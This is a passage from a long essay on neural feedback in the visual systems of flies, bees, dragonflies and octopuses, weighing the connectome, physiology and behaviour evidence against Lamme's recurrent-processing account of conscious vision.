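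From the lamina onwards, signals for increases and decreases in brightness travel along partly separate routes, the ON and OFF pathways. In a typical ON chain, L1 connects to a medulla cell called Mi1, which connects to T4. T4 responds to bright edges moving in a particular direction, and T5, whose inputs include a cell called Tm1, responds in the same way to dark edges. However, L1, L2 and L3 all contribute to both pathways, according to a 2023 review, *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior*.

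T4 and T5 send their output to the lobula plate, where much larger cells combine motion signals from across the visual field. Some cells in the lobula respond to objects instead. LC11 cells respond most strongly to small objects, and LC15 cells to long, thin moving bars. Projection neurons carry these signals to the central brain, where they mix with signals from the other senses.

This circuitry repeats in about 800 columns, one for each unit of the eye. Each column processes a patch of the scene about 5 degrees wide, and adjacent columns process adjacent patches. Fifteen cell types, including L1, Mi1 and two feedback types, C2 and C3, occur once in nearly every column.

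### How many neurons run in each direction

| | Female fly (2024) | Male fly (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Neurons within the optic lobe** | about 38,500, in 227 types | nearly 50,000 |
| **From the optic lobe to the central brain** | about 3,900 | about 4,500, in 352 types |
| **From the central brain to the optic lobe** | about 250 | about 270, in 104 types |

The columns of the table are only roughly comparable, because the teams defined their categories differently and each missed some cells. Matsliah and colleagues, for example, list 4,700 photoreceptors separately. The full male inventory contains about 53,000 neurons of 732 types and some 49 million connections. By either count, about 16 neurons project out of the optic lobe for every one that projects into it from the central brain. Most of the optic lobe's wiring is internal. In the female, 77 per cent of the local neurons' synapses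 are with other local neurons.

In *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted loops across the whole female fruit fly brain. They ignored connections with fewer than five synapses, which left 127,978 neurons and about 2.6 million connections. According to the preprint, if one neuron connects to another, the second connects back in 13.8 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.016 per cent in a randomly wired network of the same density. Nearby neurons are more likely to connect, but the excess remained when the researchers allowed for distance. About 61 per cent of the neurons (77,607) belong to at least one reciprocal pair.

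The medulla has many reciprocally connected pairs of neurons relative to its density of connections. It also has more three-neuron cycles than expected by chance. In these cycles, a signal passes through two other neurons before returning to the first. Most other regions of the fly's brain have fewer such cycles than expected by chance.

The most common reciprocal pair consists of an excitatory neuron and an inhibitory one. Both neurons in the two-neuron model above were excitatory, so the returning signal raised the response. If the second neuron instead inhibits the first with the same strength, the response starts at 1, dips to 0.75 and settles at 0.8. This kind of loop reduces a strong initial response, and many of the fly's identified feedback cells seem to have a similar effect.

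### Back to the photoreceptors

In the shortest feedback loop, L2 and the amacrine cells receive input from photoreceptors R1 to R6 and form synapses back onto them. *Network Adaptation Improves Temporal Representation of Naturalistic Stimuli in Drosophila Eye* describes how *Drosophila* photoreceptors and lamina cells jointly shape their voltage responses. A photoreceptor's signal therefore depends partly on the cells it signals to.

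*Evidence for Dynamic Network Regulation of Drosophila Photoreceptor Function* reports what happens without this feedback in mutant flies that lack histamine, the transmitter photoreceptors use to signal to other neurons. The mutants' photoreceptors still responded to light but could not drive the next cells, so they received no changing feedback from those cells. Their signalling properties and performance changed. When the researchers restored transmission, the feedback returned, and photoreceptor function and vision went back to normal. Some of the changes in the mutants were slow compensation for the missing signals, so not every difference shows what feedback does from moment to moment. The recovery is still good evidence that photoreceptors depend on feedback as light levels change.

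R7 and R8 also inhibit each other and receive inhibitory feedback from cells in the outer medulla. The fly needs both kinds of inhibition to produce colour-opponent signals, in which one range of wavelengths excites a neuron and another inhibits it.

### From the medulla to the lamina

C2 and C3 are inhibitory cells that run from the medulla back to the lamina. In *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*, Henning, Ketkar and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of both cell types with a fluorescent calcium indicator. Both responded when light increased and showed no preference for any direction of motion. Each cell responded to a region of the visual field about 15 to 18 degrees wide, or roughly three columns. The cells therefore carry information about where and when the scene became brighter.

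Wiring data show that C2 forms synapses on L1, L2 and L5 in the lamina and on Mi1 and Tm1 in the medulla. C3 contacts many of the same cell types. According to Matsliah and colleagues, the strongest inputs to C2 and C3 come from L1 and L5, so there is a short loop from L1 to C2 and back.

Henning and colleagues blocked the cells' output to find out what this inhibition does. Without C2's output, Mi1 responded more strongly to a flash, and its response to changing light came later. It still responded to the same region of the scene. T4 cells normally hardly react when the whole screen brightens, but they responded strongly when either C2 or C3 was silent. They also became less selective for direction, because they responded more to motion in the wrong direction. T5 cells became less selective when C2 was silent, and even less so when both C2 and C3 were.

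Feedforward models had previously accounted well for motion responses in T4 and T5, so the experiment is important evidence that the fly's visual pathway is not a one-way chain in practice. It doesn't isolate feedback to the lamina, though, because C2 and C3 also have output synapses throughout the medulla, including direct ones onto Mi1, and blocking the cells removes all of their output at once. This uncertainty matters little for the sensory-feedback reading, which accepts lateral signals as well as feedback, but it would matter for a theory that required the signal to return to an earlier stage.

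Two wide-field cell types, Lawf1 and Lawf2, also run from the medulla to the lamina, but each cell spreads over many columns. Lawf1 sends signals to L2, L3 and the photoreceptors. Matsliah and colleagues trace a loop of four cell types in which L3 connects to Mi9, Mi9 to Mi10, Mi10 to Lawf1, and Lawf1 back to L3. Since L3 responds to the overall level of light rather than to contrast, the loop may regulate signals about brightness, but this is a guess based on the wiring.

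### Recording from a wide-field feedback cell

More is known about Lawf2, which Tuthill, Nern and colleagues (2014) studied in *Wide-Field Feedback Neurons Dynamically Tune Early Visual Processing*. Each optic lobe has about 140 of these cells. A single cell collects signals in the medulla and sends a branch to about 28 columns of the lamina. The branches overlap, so each lamina column receives input from about five cells. The researchers attached a marker to proteins found at output synapses and saw it in the lamina but not in the medulla, which indicates that Lawf2 carries signals only from the medulla back to the lamina.

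They then fixed a fly's head in place, put an electrode on the body of a single Lawf2 cell and showed patterns to the fly on a screen of green lights. The cell responded most when the whole screen flickered slowly, once or twice a second. Faster flicker produced spikes only when it began. The direction of a moving pattern made no difference. The first spike came more than 50 milliseconds after the light went on, whereas the large motion-sensitive cells of the lobula plate respond after about 30. The feedforward sweep can thus reach a late stage of the fly's visual system before this feedback begins. Events occur in the same order in Lamme's monkeys, but the timescale in the fly is much shorter.

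Tuthill and colleagues also recorded from four cells while the flies were flying. During flight, the cells fired more spikes in response to a flash and fired them sooner. Adding octopamine, a chemical related to noradrenaline, had the same effects in resting flies. It also shifted the cells' peak sensitivity towards faster flicker.

Octopamine could have had this effect by changing the cells that drive Lawf2, so the researchers bypassed those cells and injected current directly into Lawf2. With octopamine present, the delay before the first spike fell from about 19 to 10 milliseconds. They then blocked synaptic transmission with cadmium. The Lawf2 cells no longer responded to light, but octopamine still made them more excitable, which shows that it acts on Lawf2 itself.

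In the last experiment, the researchers silenced Lawf2 genetically and tethered the flies inside a cylinder of lights. They measured steering by comparing the beats of the left and right wings. Flies without working Lawf2 cells steered more strongly in response to slow motion. An earlier survey by the same group had found only subtle effects on motion responses, so the feedback seems to matter mainly for the slow signals the cells are tuned to.

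Tuthill and colleagues conclude that Lawf2 subtracts slow changes in brightness from the signals that enter the motion pathway. Slow changes dominate natural scenes and are mostly redundant, so removing them leaves more of the neurons' limited range for the rest of the signal. The conclusion fits both the recordings and the behaviour, but the steps between them are inferred. In the later connectome, Lawf2's strongest target is Lai, a lamina cell that probably carries inhibition between neighbouring columns, so at least part of the subtraction may be indirect.

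### Lateral and amacrine cells

The largest lateral cells, such as CT1 and Am1, are single inhibitory neurons that each connect with more than 10,000 other cells. CT1 receives much of the output of Tm9, one of the main inputs to T5. Lin and colleagues include CT1 among 1,863 neurons that make most of their connections within one region and have unusually many reciprocal partners. Other researchers had already described it as a source of feedback inhibition across a whole region. However, some of these large cells keep activity in one branch separate from activity in another, so one neuron can work as many small local circuits. A connectome maps the branches but doesn't show how far a signal spreads along them.

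Other lateral connections seem more specific. Three types of medulla cell, known together as Dm3, have branches that form stripes, with each type's stripes running in a different direction. Nern and colleagues found that each type sends signals, probably inhibitory, to the other two and to one of three further types. Those three further types together are the main inputs to LC15, the cell that prefers long, thin bars. This looks like competition between orientations. In the lobula, a cell type called Li14 receives its strongest input from the T5 cells that prefer one direction of motion, and sends its strongest output back to T5 cells of all four preferred directions.

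This wiring suggests that Dm3 and Li14 carry information about orientation and direction, which C2, C3 and Lawf2 do not. If recordings confirm this, either cell type would be a better candidate than those three for the kind of interaction Lamme describes, in which neurons that code for different features influence one another.

### From the central brain to the optic lobe

About 270 neurons enter the optic lobe from the central brain. They belong to 104 types, most of which consist of a single neuron. Several populations of inhibitory cells with smaller fields end in the lobula plate, and other types target particular layers of the medulla or lobula. Though few, these neurons include many of the cells that Lin and colleagues call "broadcasters", which are highly connected neurons that send signals to at least five times as many cells as they receive signals from.

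Some feedback neurons release octopamine and probably adjust vision when the fly moves. The strongest input to the neuron Lawf2 is a cell that may use octopamine, which would explain why flight changes Lawf2's responses. Another neuron, LoVC1, controls whether particular visual signals get through during social behaviour. Researchers know the shape and connections of most of the others, but not their function.

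### Gain control, state signals and stimulus content

A backward connection in a connectome can control gain, carry signals about the animal's own state or movement, or feed back the content of the stimulus. The distinction among these functions is the most important one for the present question. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, notes that synapse count is only a rough guide to connection strength, and that a wiring diagram omits neurons' changing activity and the chemicals that alter their responses.

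Gain control keeps responses within a useful range. *Neural pathways and computations that achieve stable contrast processing* describes one common form, in which the pooled activity of a neuron's neighbours scales its response. In the formulas below, x_i is the feedforward input to neuron i in an early stage, c is a constant, g is a number that depends on the animal's state, and b_i is the feedback to neuron i from later cells that respond to particular features.

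```
gain control:      response_i = x_i / (c + average of all x)
state signal:      response_i = g · x_i
content feedback:  response_i = x_i + b_i
```

Suppose three neurons receive inputs of 4, 1 and 1 from one image and 1, 4 and 1 from another. The average is 2 in both cases, so if c is also 2, gain control divides every input by 4 for both images. A brighter image would raise the pooled signal, but the signal carries no information about where the bright patch is. The state signal g, which might be 1 at rest and 1.5 in flight, carries no information about the image at all. Content feedback can differ between the two images, and it can change one neuron's response without changing its neighbours'.

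Some signals about an animal's own movement are specific to a particular movement. An efference copy, for example, is an internal copy of a self-generated signal that lets an animal cancel the sensory effects of its own movements. If a fly turns left, the whole scene moves right across its eyes, and an efference copy would have to match that turn. Octopamine does not do this. It makes Lawf2 more excitable during flight, but the experiments provide no evidence that its effect depends on which way the fly turns.

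Some cells do not fit into one category. Lawf2 responds to the current stimulus, reduces slow signals over a wide area and changes its sensitivity during flight, so it combines gain control with a state signal. C2 and C3 sharpen responses in time, which resembles gain control, but they also return a signal from a small part of the scene. The feedback behind colour-opponent signals more clearly carries content, since its effect depends on wavelength.

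Gain control satisfies the sensory-feedback reading as it stands, because the returning signal comes from the visual pathway and alters its response to the current stimulus. A state signal alone does not, because it originates outside the pathway and is the same whatever the animal sees. Octopamine provides such a signal in the fly, and Lamme warns that a slow arousal signal can look like feedback in a recording. A defender could tighten the reading by requiring feedback to carry content, which would bring it closer to the experiment with unseen faces that Lamme cites.

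### Bees and dragonflies

The detailed evidence above comes almost entirely from one species of fruit fly, but the basic plan of the optic lobe is much older than fruit flies. Nern and colleagues note that corresponding regions exist across the pancrustaceans, the group that contains insects and crustaceans, and that even the microwasp *Megaphragma*, a relative of bees, passes visual signals through a comparable series of steps. Dragonflies split from the lineage leading to flies and bees before those two diverged, so the parts of the plan that dragonflies share with flies probably go back to an early insect.

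This makes feedback in the optic lobes of bees and dragonflies likely. It does not show that these insects have equivalents of C2 or Lawf2, or that such cells would have the same effects in an animal that learns what flowers look like or catches prey in the air. Nobody has a whole-brain connectome of either animal to compare with the fly's. The fruit fly connectomes are still the most complex completed so far, according to *A Complex Network-Based Approach for Detecting and Characterizing Power Neurons in Drosophila*, and bee and dragonfly brains are considerably larger.

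Honeybee behaviour hints at feedback to the optic lobe. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, describe honeybees that learned to tell camouflaged shapes apart only after practising on uncamouflaged ones. Past experience clearly changed how the bees used what they saw, but the change could have occurred in the central brain without any signal returning to the optic lobe.

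### Does the fly meet the two readings?

The fly easily meets the minimal reading. Lin and colleagues found that 93.3 per cent of the neurons in its brain belong to a single network in which a signal could travel from any neuron to any other, following each connection in the direction it transmits. Each of these neurons therefore lies on at least one closed loop. Reciprocal connections are about as common in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has no image-forming eyes, so they are not limited to animals with elaborate vision. Anyone who accepts the minimal reading has to count the worm as conscious too, and can decide about the fly without a connectome of its optic lobe.

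The fly also meets the sensory-feedback reading, on both experimental and anatomical evidence. Photoreceptors change when they lose feedback from later cells, and T4 becomes less selective for direction when C2 and C3 are silent. Neither result depends on octopamine or on signals from the central brain. The colour feedback and C2 and C3 probably also meet the stricter version, which requires feedback to carry content, though the content is simple. The same is probably true of bees and dragonflies, but the evidence for them is mainly the anatomy they share with flies.

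But the vertebrate retina also satisfies the sensory-feedback reading. Henning and colleagues point out that its horizontal cells feed back onto photoreceptors and its amacrine cells onto the next cells in the pathway, and that this feedback adapts the retina to light and sharpens its responses in time. Feedback does much the same in the fly's lamina and medulla. Few people believe that a retina has visual experiences of its own, and everyone else must reject the sensory-feedback reading or add a further condition. The feedback identified so far in the fly's optic lobe is therefore only weak evidence that the fly sees consciously.

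## What feedback does when insects see

The perceptual-organisation reading requires feedback to organise what insects see, not only to adjust the strength and timing of signals. If feedback does this, experiments on flies, bees and dragonflies should show some of the effects that Lamme found in monkeys, such as a signal that distinguishes a figure from its background and disappears under anaesthesia.

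### Anaesthesia in the fly brain

Isoflurane, a general anaesthetic gas, makes both people and flies unresponsive. Many studies in mammals have found that anaesthetics weaken feedback more than feedforward signals. In *Isoflurane Impairs Low-Frequency Feedback but Leaves High-Frequency Feedforward Connectivity Intact*, Cohen, van Swinderen and Tsuchiya (2018) asked whether isoflurane does the same in flies. They used recordings of 13 female fruit flies from an earlier experiment, which Cohen, Zalucki and colleagues (2016) described in *Local Versus Global Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Visual Processing*.

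Each fly walked in place on an air-supported ball with a probe inserted sideways through its eye and about halfway across its brain. The probe's 16 electrodes, spaced 25 micrometres apart, recorded local field potentials, which are voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many nearby neurons. The researchers grouped six recording channels as optic lobe and another six as central brain. They analysed 18 seconds of rest, without visual stimulation, in plain air and again in 0.6 per cent isoflurane, a concentration at which the flies no longer reacted to puffs of air.

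The researchers estimated the direction of influence with a statistical measure called Granger causality. One signal Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other signal's future. They calculated this for all 36 pairings of an optic lobe channel with a central one, at each frequency, and compared the two directions with an index:

```
index = (feedforward − feedback) / (feedforward + feedback)
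```

Feedforward here means influence from the optic lobe on the central brain, and feedback means the reverse. If feedforward is 2 and feedback is 3, the index is −0.2. An anaesthetic that halved both would leave the index at −0.2, so the index changes only if one direction loses proportionally more than the other.

In awake flies, feedback was stronger than feedforward influence between 0.1 and 5 hertz, and weaker between 10 and 45 hertz. Monkeys and people show a similar division between lower-frequency feedback and higher-frequency feedforward signals. Isoflurane reduced influence in both directions. Feedback was no longer stronger in the low band, but the balance between feedback and feedforward influence in the high band did not change.

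The result resembles the findings in mammals, but the experiment is not equivalent to Lamme's, because his monkeys were looking at a figure and the flies had no stimulus. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the influences they measured carried sensory information. They also had recordings of the flies watching flickering lights, but the flicker dominated the signal and made those recordings unsuitable for this analysis.

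Granger causality does not prove that a signal travelled along a feedback connection. If a third group of neurons drove the central brain first and the optic lobe slightly later, central activity would help predict optic lobe activity without causing it. A fly's heartbeat, which can show up in central recordings at 2 to 4 hertz, could also have distorted the low-frequency band. The researchers made this unlikely by subtracting neighbouring channels from each other and by repeating the analysis without three flies whose recordings showed signs of a heartbeat.

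A more serious problem is that isoflurane reduced slow activity in the central brain more than in the optic lobe. A less active central brain would send back less, even if its feedback connections worked normally. Cohen and colleagues mention this explanation for a study of ferrets, and it fits their own fly results equally well. Their probe also measured influence over the long distance between the optic lobe and the central brain, while most feedback in the fly's visual system runs within the optic lobe. The study is therefore modest evidence that anaesthesia disrupts large-scale feedback in flies, but it did not test the connection between feedback and perceptual organisation.

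### Illusory contours

Bees provide more direct evidence about perceptual organisation. In *Pattern recognition in bees*, van Hateren, Srinivasan and Wait (1990) tested honeybees on Kanizsa rectangles, four-sided versions of the triangle used in the human masking experiments.

The bees flew into a Y-shaped box and chose between two tunnels, each ending in a patterned disc. One disc had sugar water behind it. During training, both discs had black and white stripes of random widths, slanting one way on the rewarded disc and the other way on the unrewarded one. The researchers kept changing the stripes and swapping the tunnels, so the slant was the only reliable clue. After 20 to 40 rewards, the bees chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. They then saw pairs of new patterns with the same two slants.

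| Test patterns | Correct choices | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| White rectangles with real edges | 80% | 89 |
| Kanizsa rectangles | 62% | 275 |
| The same black discs, each turned by 90 degrees | 51% | 241 |

Turning the discs in place destroys the illusory rectangle for a human viewer but leaves equal numbers of edges in the two orientations. The bees' success with the Kanizsa rectangles is therefore hard to explain by the position of the discs or a simple count of edges.

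The effect was small, though. The hundreds of choices came from only four to seven bees per experiment, and the difference between the Kanizsa rectangles and the turned discs was only moderately significant (P < 0.025). Van Hateren and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and did not claim that bees perceive illusory contours as humans do.

In *Insect perception of illusory contours* (1992), Horridge, Zhang and O'Carroll tested bees with a different illusion. When one half of a striped pattern is shifted relative to the other, people see an edge where the halves meet, although no line is drawn there. According to *Seeing more than meets the eye* (Nieder, 2002), a review of such illusions in animals, bees trained on ordinary stripes failed to transfer what they had learned to the illusory edge. However, bees trained on a vertical or horizontal illusory edge then chose solid bars with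 the matching orientation.

The success supports the idea that bees treat the fault line as an edge. The failure is puzzling, because van Hateren's bees had transferred what they learned from real stripes to an illusory figure. The fault line may have been a weaker stimulus than the Kanizsa rectangle, or the bees may have first learned something about the stripes other than their orientation.

Horridge and colleagues also recorded from a neuron in a dragonfly's lobula that preferred bars moving in a particular direction. It responded strongly when an illusory edge moved that way. This shows that the insect optic lobe can signal such an edge before the information reaches the central brain. But Nieder points out that it is the only neuron of this kind reported in insects. In barn owls, 91 per cent of the tested cells in the primary visual forebrain responded to illusory edges of the same type.

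Responses to moving fault-line patterns may also be an artefact. Nieder discusses computer simulations in which these patterns excite ordinary visual neurons that have no special mechanism for completing contours. He answers this concern for monkeys by noting that their neurons prefer the same orientation when the pattern is stationary and also respond to Kanizsa figures, which the simulations do not explain. For the dragonfly, he reviews only responses to moving fault lines.

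### Joining edges without feedback

Even if insects complete contours, they may not need feedback to do so. Nieder describes Peterhans and von der Heydt's feedforward model of how the monkey's brain might detect an illusory contour. Some cells respond best where a line ends. A later "contour cell" adds the signals from several such cells, arranged in a row, to the signal from a cell that detects ordinary edges. If enough lines end along the same path, the contour cell responds as though there were an edge.

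We can remove the feedback connection from the earlier four-neuron gap-filling circuit in the same way. The second-stage neuron still responds to the interrupted line and could still guide the animal's behaviour. The only difference is that the first-stage neuron at the gap no longer fires.

Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a bee completes a contour through feedback. Recordings from two stages of visual processing can give a better idea. Nieder cites an experiment by Lee and Nguyen in which monkeys attended to a Kanizsa square. Neurons in V2, the second visual area, responded to the illusory edge earlier than neurons in V1 did. Since V1 receives the visual signal first, the delay suggests that feedback from V2, or slower lateral interaction within V1, produced V1's response.

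Nieder concludes that feedforward processing is largely sufficient to explain the perception of illusory contours and that feedback may modify it. The simple feedforward model does not explain, for example, why the illusory triangle looks brighter than its surroundings and seems to lie in front of the discs. These features make the triangle look like an object to us, but the insect experiments tested neither of them. Bees could choose the correct slant by detecting a contour, without seeing a bright rectangle in front of four discs.

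### Whole shapes or separate edges

Bees may not combine edges into shapes. Adrian Horridge, who led the 1992 study, later rejected the idea that bees reconstruct a pattern. In *The anti-intuitive visual system of the honey bee*, he concludes that their edge detectors cover about 3 degrees each, work independently and do not combine to represent lines or shapes. Instead, the visual system adds up the responses of each type of detector within a region, and the bee learns the totals.

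In one experiment on this question, bees chose between two discs, each with two bars that formed an arrowhead. The arrowhead pointed up on the rewarded disc and down on the other. When both arrowheads appeared lower on their discs, the bees reversed their choices, although each arrowhead still pointed the same way. The shift had changed which bars pointed towards the centre of the disc and which lay across that direction. The bees had apparently learned how the bars lay relative to the centre and ignored the arrowhead.

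In a similar result from the 1990 study, seven bees failed to learn the difference between two striped discs with the same slant but different arrangements of stripes. They were still choosing at chance after 70 to 90 rewards each. So the bees that passed the Kanizsa test had learned a slant, and their success does not show that they saw a rectangle.

Zhang, Srinivasan and Collett (1995), in *Convergent processing in honeybee vision*, provide evidence on the other side. They report that bees that have learned a shape through one kind of visual signal can recognise it through another. Mammals do this when they recognise a shape from an outline, random dots or motion. Unless the bees could use a simpler clue common to both displays, such as a slant, their visual systems must represent something about the shape that does not depend on any single kind of edge.

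These findings conflict less than they seem to. A bee could detect the orientation of a large form by combining signals from many places and still store too little of the layout to recognise an arrowhead. This limited perceptual organisation would fall well short of the unified objects in Lamme's account.

### Figures that only motion reveals

Flies can use motion to separate a figure from its background. A fly turns towards a patch of texture that moves relative to an identical texture behind it, although the patch would be invisible if both moved together. In 1983, Werner Reichardt, Tomaso Poggio and Klaus Hausen proposed a circuit that could explain this ability in houseflies. Local detectors signal motion at each point of the image, and wide-field cells pool these signals and inhibit each detector's output. The circuit therefore suppresses signals from motion across the whole scene but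 lets through those from a small moving patch.

A simplified version shows why the ability doesn't reveal whether feedback is involved. Suppose ten detectors are tuned to rightward motion. Each has an input m of 1 when its part of the scene moves right, and 0 otherwise. The pooled inhibition could come from the detectors' inputs or from their own final responses:

```
feedforward:  response_i = m_i / (2 + sum of all m)
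feedback:     response_i = m_i / (2 + sum of all responses)
```

If the whole scene moves right, each detector's response is about 0.08 in the feedforward circuit and 0.23 in the feedback circuit. If only a figure covering two detectors moves right while the background moves left, the response of each of those two rises to 0.25 in the feedforward circuit and 0.37 in the feedback circuit. Both circuits pick out the figure by gain control, without needing to represent its outline or shape.

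In 2015, Jacob Aptekar and colleagues recorded calcium signals in fruit fly cells that carry information from the lobula to the central brain. Some of these cells responded similarly to different kinds of moving figure but differently when only the background moved. One type responded to a figure's leading edge, and background motion suppressed its response. These cells convey that a figure is present. This supports the behavioural evidence for figure-ground separation in flies, making it stronger than the evidence for illusory contours in bees. But they are output cells, and their responses could result from feedforward, lateral or feedback signals at earlier stages.

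Lamme's experiments showed more, because the late response in his monkeys marked the whole figure. To steer towards a figure, a fly only needs to know roughly where it is.

### Attention in the optic lobe

Attention also affects the visual systems of insects. Paulk, Stacey and colleagues (2014), in *Selective attention in the honeybee optic lobes precedes behavioral choices*, recorded brain activity from tethered bees that selected virtual objects by walking. A later review, *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, explains that the bees walked on an air-supported ball, which let them bring an image of a green bar in front of their eyes.

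Activity specific to an object rose when the bee controlled the object's position and fell when it did not. When two objects competed, activity in the optic lobes preceded the bee's choice between them. Paulk and colleagues suggest that attention-like selection happens very early in the bee's visual system.

Flies show related effects. In *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain*, van Swinderen (2012) made competing stimuli flicker at different rates so that he could identify the brain's response to each by its frequency. The response to a flickering object grew when a fly steered to keep it in view. *Behavioural and neural responses of crabs show evidence for selective attention* cites another experiment, in which flies saw competing motion on their left and right and tried to turn towards one side at a time. Output from the optic lobe on the chosen side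 increased, while output from the other lobe fell.

These results suggest that a signal about the animal's behaviour reaches the optic lobe, and feedback from the central brain is an obvious route. But some of the results could have other explanations. A bee that controls an object can keep it in front of its eyes, which changes the image they receive. Two optic lobes that inhibit each other could produce alternating activity. And if the stronger response determines the choice, it will come before the choice even without feedback from the central brain.

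Attention is also weak evidence of consciousness under Lamme's theory in particular, because the theory separates the two, so an attention effect in a bee could occur in either conscious or unconscious vision. The same experiment would be more informative for a workspace theorist, who thinks attention helps bring a signal into consciousness.

It bears slightly on perceptual organisation, since an animal that selects an object has to distinguish it from others. But a bee choosing between a bar on the left and one on the right could tell them apart by location alone.

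### Masking an insect's vision

In van Hateren's experiment, the patterns stayed in place while the bees approached, so the visual system had time to combine information from many glances. Backward masking would come closer to the human evidence. A researcher could flash a Kanizsa rectangle at a trained bee and follow it with a second image after a varying delay. If the mask at some delay left the bee unable to choose between illusory rectangles but still able to choose between real ones, the result would resemble those of human masking experiments.

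Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, calls for a systematic search in invertebrates for the abilities that conscious perception seems to make easier, and for tests of whether masking disrupts them together. If a mask shown after the stimulus disrupted these abilities together but left simpler responses intact, that would suggest that the animal processes what it sees in two different ways.

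Researchers could not simply apply the delays from human experiments to insects, whose visual signals travel shorter distances and often faster. More importantly, masks in human experiments are calibrated against what people say they saw. Without such reports, researchers could find a delay at which the bee loses an ability, but they would need a theory to conclude that it had also lost an experience. As in humans, a mask might also interfere with slow feedforward processing instead of feedback.

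### What behaviour shows about experience

Chittka and colleagues argue that evidence from several areas makes it increasingly probable that insects have some form of subjective experience, though they accept that formal certainty is impossible. For example, bees repeatedly return to an area where they can roll small balls, without any reward. They also respond more favourably to ambiguous stimuli after an unexpected reward and more cautiously after a simulated attack. Bumblebees that have learned to avoid robotic spiders on artificial flowers later reject some safe flowers too, as if they had imagined a spider.

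Chittka and colleagues answer the objection that such behaviour is just instinct by arguing that human parental love and grief are also partly instinctive. An innate origin therefore does not show that a state is unfelt.

Critics such as Adamo, Allen-Hermanson and Hill think that insects could do all this without experiencing anything. Birch, who summarises their position without adopting it, says they regard insects as "natural zombies", cognitively sophisticated animals with no conscious experiences. These critics often argue that engineers could build a robot with the same abilities, and that we would not think this made the robot conscious.

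There are biological examples of the same gap. Birch mentions that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid harmful stimuli after being disconnected from the brain. Chittka and colleagues describe learned helplessness, in which an animal that could not escape an unpleasant stimulus later stops trying even when it can. This looks like despair, but researchers have induced it in decapitated cockroaches. Chittka and colleagues respond that antidepressants relieve such states in some intact insects and would be unlikely to do so in an animal with a disconnected brain. That would show that the brain contributes to the state, but not that the animal feels it.

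The critics are right that such abilities alone do not establish experience. But this does not show that insects lack it, because an intact animal may rely on experience to do what a severed nerve cord does without it. On Lamme's theory, behaviour is only evidence of the processing behind it, so neither the robot's abilities nor the bee's would settle whether either is conscious.

The bees' false alarms about spiders show that this clue can be ambiguous. After an attack, bees may see a spider that isn't there, which would suggest that expectation alters their perception. Or they may just become more willing to reject a flower that looks doubtful. An experiment would have to separate these two effects, as Lamme tried to do in monkeys, before the false alarms could count as evidence of feedback.

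### Do insects meet the perceptual-organisation reading?

Insects probably meet this reading's requirement for organisation, at least in a basic form. A fly that finds a moving patch against an identical texture has separated a figure from its background, even if it represents little about the figure's shape. How much this matters depends on how much organisation is required, which Lamme does not specify. Horridge's later work is a good reason to doubt that bees meet a demanding standard.

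The role of recurrence remains unproven. The fly anaesthesia study measured something that may be feedback but did not involve a figure, and the experiments with figures and contours did not isolate feedback. The fly's optic lobe contains many recurrent connections, so some of them plausibly contribute to seeing figures and contours, but their presence does not show which tasks they perform.

The closest equivalent of Lamme's original experiment would be to record from a neuron in the fly's medulla while the same texture covered the patch of the scene that the neuron responds to, first as part of a figure and then as part of the background. It would be a promising sign if the neuron's response started out the same in both cases and later grew stronger for the figure. If silencing feedback from later cells removed that difference and stopped the fly from finding the figure, the insect would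 meet both parts of the reading.

The experiment could instead show that a fly's later cells detect figures without changing the responses of earlier ones, and that lateral connections play no part. The fly's visual system would then be organising the scene in a feedforward sweep. Under Lamme's theory, this processing would be unconscious, however well the fly used what it saw.

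## Feedback in the visual pathway of octopuses and cuttlefish

Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid have the largest brains of any invertebrates, and much of each brain processes vision. Like our eyes, theirs have a single lens that forms an image on a retina, but the two kinds of eye evolved separately. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had no vision, according to *Cephalopods, vision's next frontier*, a magazine article in The Transmitter.

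The optic lobes of cephalopods and insects evolved separately, so researchers cannot infer feedback in octopuses from feedback in flies, as they can for bees. They have to look for it directly, and they have much less data on cephalopods than on flies.

### From the retina to the central brain

The octopus retina contains only photoreceptors and supporting cells, whereas a vertebrate retina has several further layers of neurons that process the signal before it leaves the eye. Octopus photoreceptors send their axons straight to the optic lobe behind the eye, where most visual processing probably takes place. Songco-Casey, Coffing and colleagues (2022) report in *Cell types and molecular architecture of the Octopus bimaculoides visual system* that the two optic lobes make up about two-thirds of the central brain.

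The British zoologist J. Z. Young described the structure of the optic lobe in the 1960s and 1970s. From the outside in, it consists of:

- **The outer granular layer**, which contains the cell bodies of amacrine cells. Their branches spread through the layer below.
- **The plexiform layer**, a dense mesh of fibres where most photoreceptor axons end.
- **The inner granular layer**, which contains more amacrine cells, neurons with two main branches, and neurons whose axons run back to the retina.
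- **The medulla**, which forms the bulk of the lobe and shares only its name with the fly's medulla. Its outer part is organised in columns, and in its inner part many fibres run sideways.

The first three layers of the optic lobe are called the "deep retina" because they may do the work of the inner layers of a vertebrate's retina. The medulla may correspond to later visual areas. Its columns probably preserve the layout of the image, as Young suggested. *Neural Organization of the Optic Lobe Changes Steadily from Late Embryonic Stage*, a 2017 study of cuttlefish, reports that fibres from the top and bottom of the retina cross behind the eye, which turns the inverted image the right way up. Each eye projects mostly to the lobe on its own side. The optic lobe sends signals to deeper regions, including those for learning, memory and movement.

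The usual neuron count for the common octopus comes from Young, who estimated in 1963 that the two optic lobes contain about 130 million neurons and the rest of the central brain about 40 million. By this estimate, one octopus optic lobe has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a fruit fly optic lobe. But the number depends on the animal's age, because octopuses keep adding neurons as they grow. In six-week-old two-spot octopuses, Songco-Casey and colleagues classed 31 per cent of the optic lobe neurons they sampled as immature.

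### Five possible return routes

Signals could return to an earlier stage, or spread sideways within one, by at least five routes. Anatomists have traced fibres or cells for all of them, but physiologists have tested only some.

| Route | Anatomy | Physiology |
|---|---|---|
| **Optic lobe to retina** | Traced | Recorded |
| **Photoreceptor to photoreceptor** | Traced | Recorded |
| **Interneurons within the outer layers** | Traced | Effects recorded, but their source inferred |
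| **One optic lobe to the other** | Traced | Inferred from behaviour |
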